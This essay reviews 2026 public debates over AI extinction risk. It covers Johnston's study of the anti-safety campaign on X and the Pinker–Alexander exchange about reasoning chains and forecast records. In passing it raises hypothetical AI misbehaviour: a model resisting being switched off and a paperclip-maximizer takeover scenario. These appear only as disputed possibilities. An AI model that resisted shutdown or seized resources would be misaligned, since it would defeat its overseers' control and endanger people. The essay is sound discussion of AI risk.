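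In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) recounts the history of the rationalist community, including what Duncan calls its "salvation stories" and "abusive experiments". Duncan's stated reason is that former members are now asking the public to trust them on AI. This is a sensible reason, because a group's conduct is relevant when it asks people to take its word, and Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what the people building AI believe, which most readers couldn't check. But a history of the community can't show whether an AI model would resist being switched off.

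In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) examined the accusers' motives. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that had attacked AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, to political groups it funds or to the White House. They included those of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose co-founder wrote the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the *All-In* podcast. Around the same time, President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

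He acknowledged that safety groups also have plenty of money and deserve scepticism, and that some of the loudest critics had no known link to the industry. He searched for accounts that were pushing one narrative, so he can't say what share of all sceptics they make up. Each side had found money behind the other. But if Andreessen Horowitz profits from calling AI safety a cult, that doesn't refute the charge, just as the existence of Anthropic's donors doesn't refute the danger.

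### Pinker and Alexander

In a 2023 exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker said that people who fear extinction from AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. He called this habit an occupational hazard of a community that prides itself on "raw brainpower".

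Besides his diagnosis, Pinker gave a reason: these people, he said, build long chains of reasoning and add a doubtful assumption at each step, so that their ignorance multiplies. Anyone can check this argument without knowing who belongs to the community. If a forecast needs five things to happen and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 17 per cent. The dispute is then about how many steps the forecast needs and how likely each one is.

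On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He complained that Pinker had made or helped spread claims that men like Alexander feared AI only because they were male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy, and that they were paranoid.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate and said he had never criticized Alexander publicly, let alone called him names. He apologized for any unintended offence and called Alexander's integrity inspiring. He stood by his view that most of the extinction scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one in which a machine built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material, but wrote that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He also thought Alexander was taking criticism of the idea personally, which is itself a mild remark about motives.

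In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and admitted that he had not proposed the debate to seek truth. He said it would have satisfied him to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watch him squirm. He then went through four of Pinker's arguments before returning to the question of honour.

Pinker argued that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow until it becomes omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument for why progress should stop just short of human ability. He added that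 abilities tend to go together. The models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, and researchers have found a similar pattern among rats and other animals.

Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. Pinker doubted in 2022, when GPT-3 still failed at simple sums about trophies on a table, that larger models would do better, and in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sums, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

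A poor record is a much better reason to discount someone's forecasts than a guess about his motives, because it shows how accurate he has been. Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to answer this way. Mathematics doesn't require experiments, so a proof about fluids is little evidence of how quickly an AI could learn things that can only be learned through experiments, such as how a new virus spreads.

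In November, Pinker (2026) used Alexander's own forecasts against him in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Alexander had helped write the *AI 2027* scenario and put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker noted that 2027, which Alexander and his co-authors had considered the most likely year when they published the scenario, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that their median estimates were somewhat later.

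In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review, Robbins (2026) observed that Alexander and Pinker agree AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". If the odds come mostly from Alexander's overall judgement, they rest almost entirely on his say-so, and it is fair to ask about his temperament. The same is true of Pinker's word "preposterous", which is not a numerical estimate.
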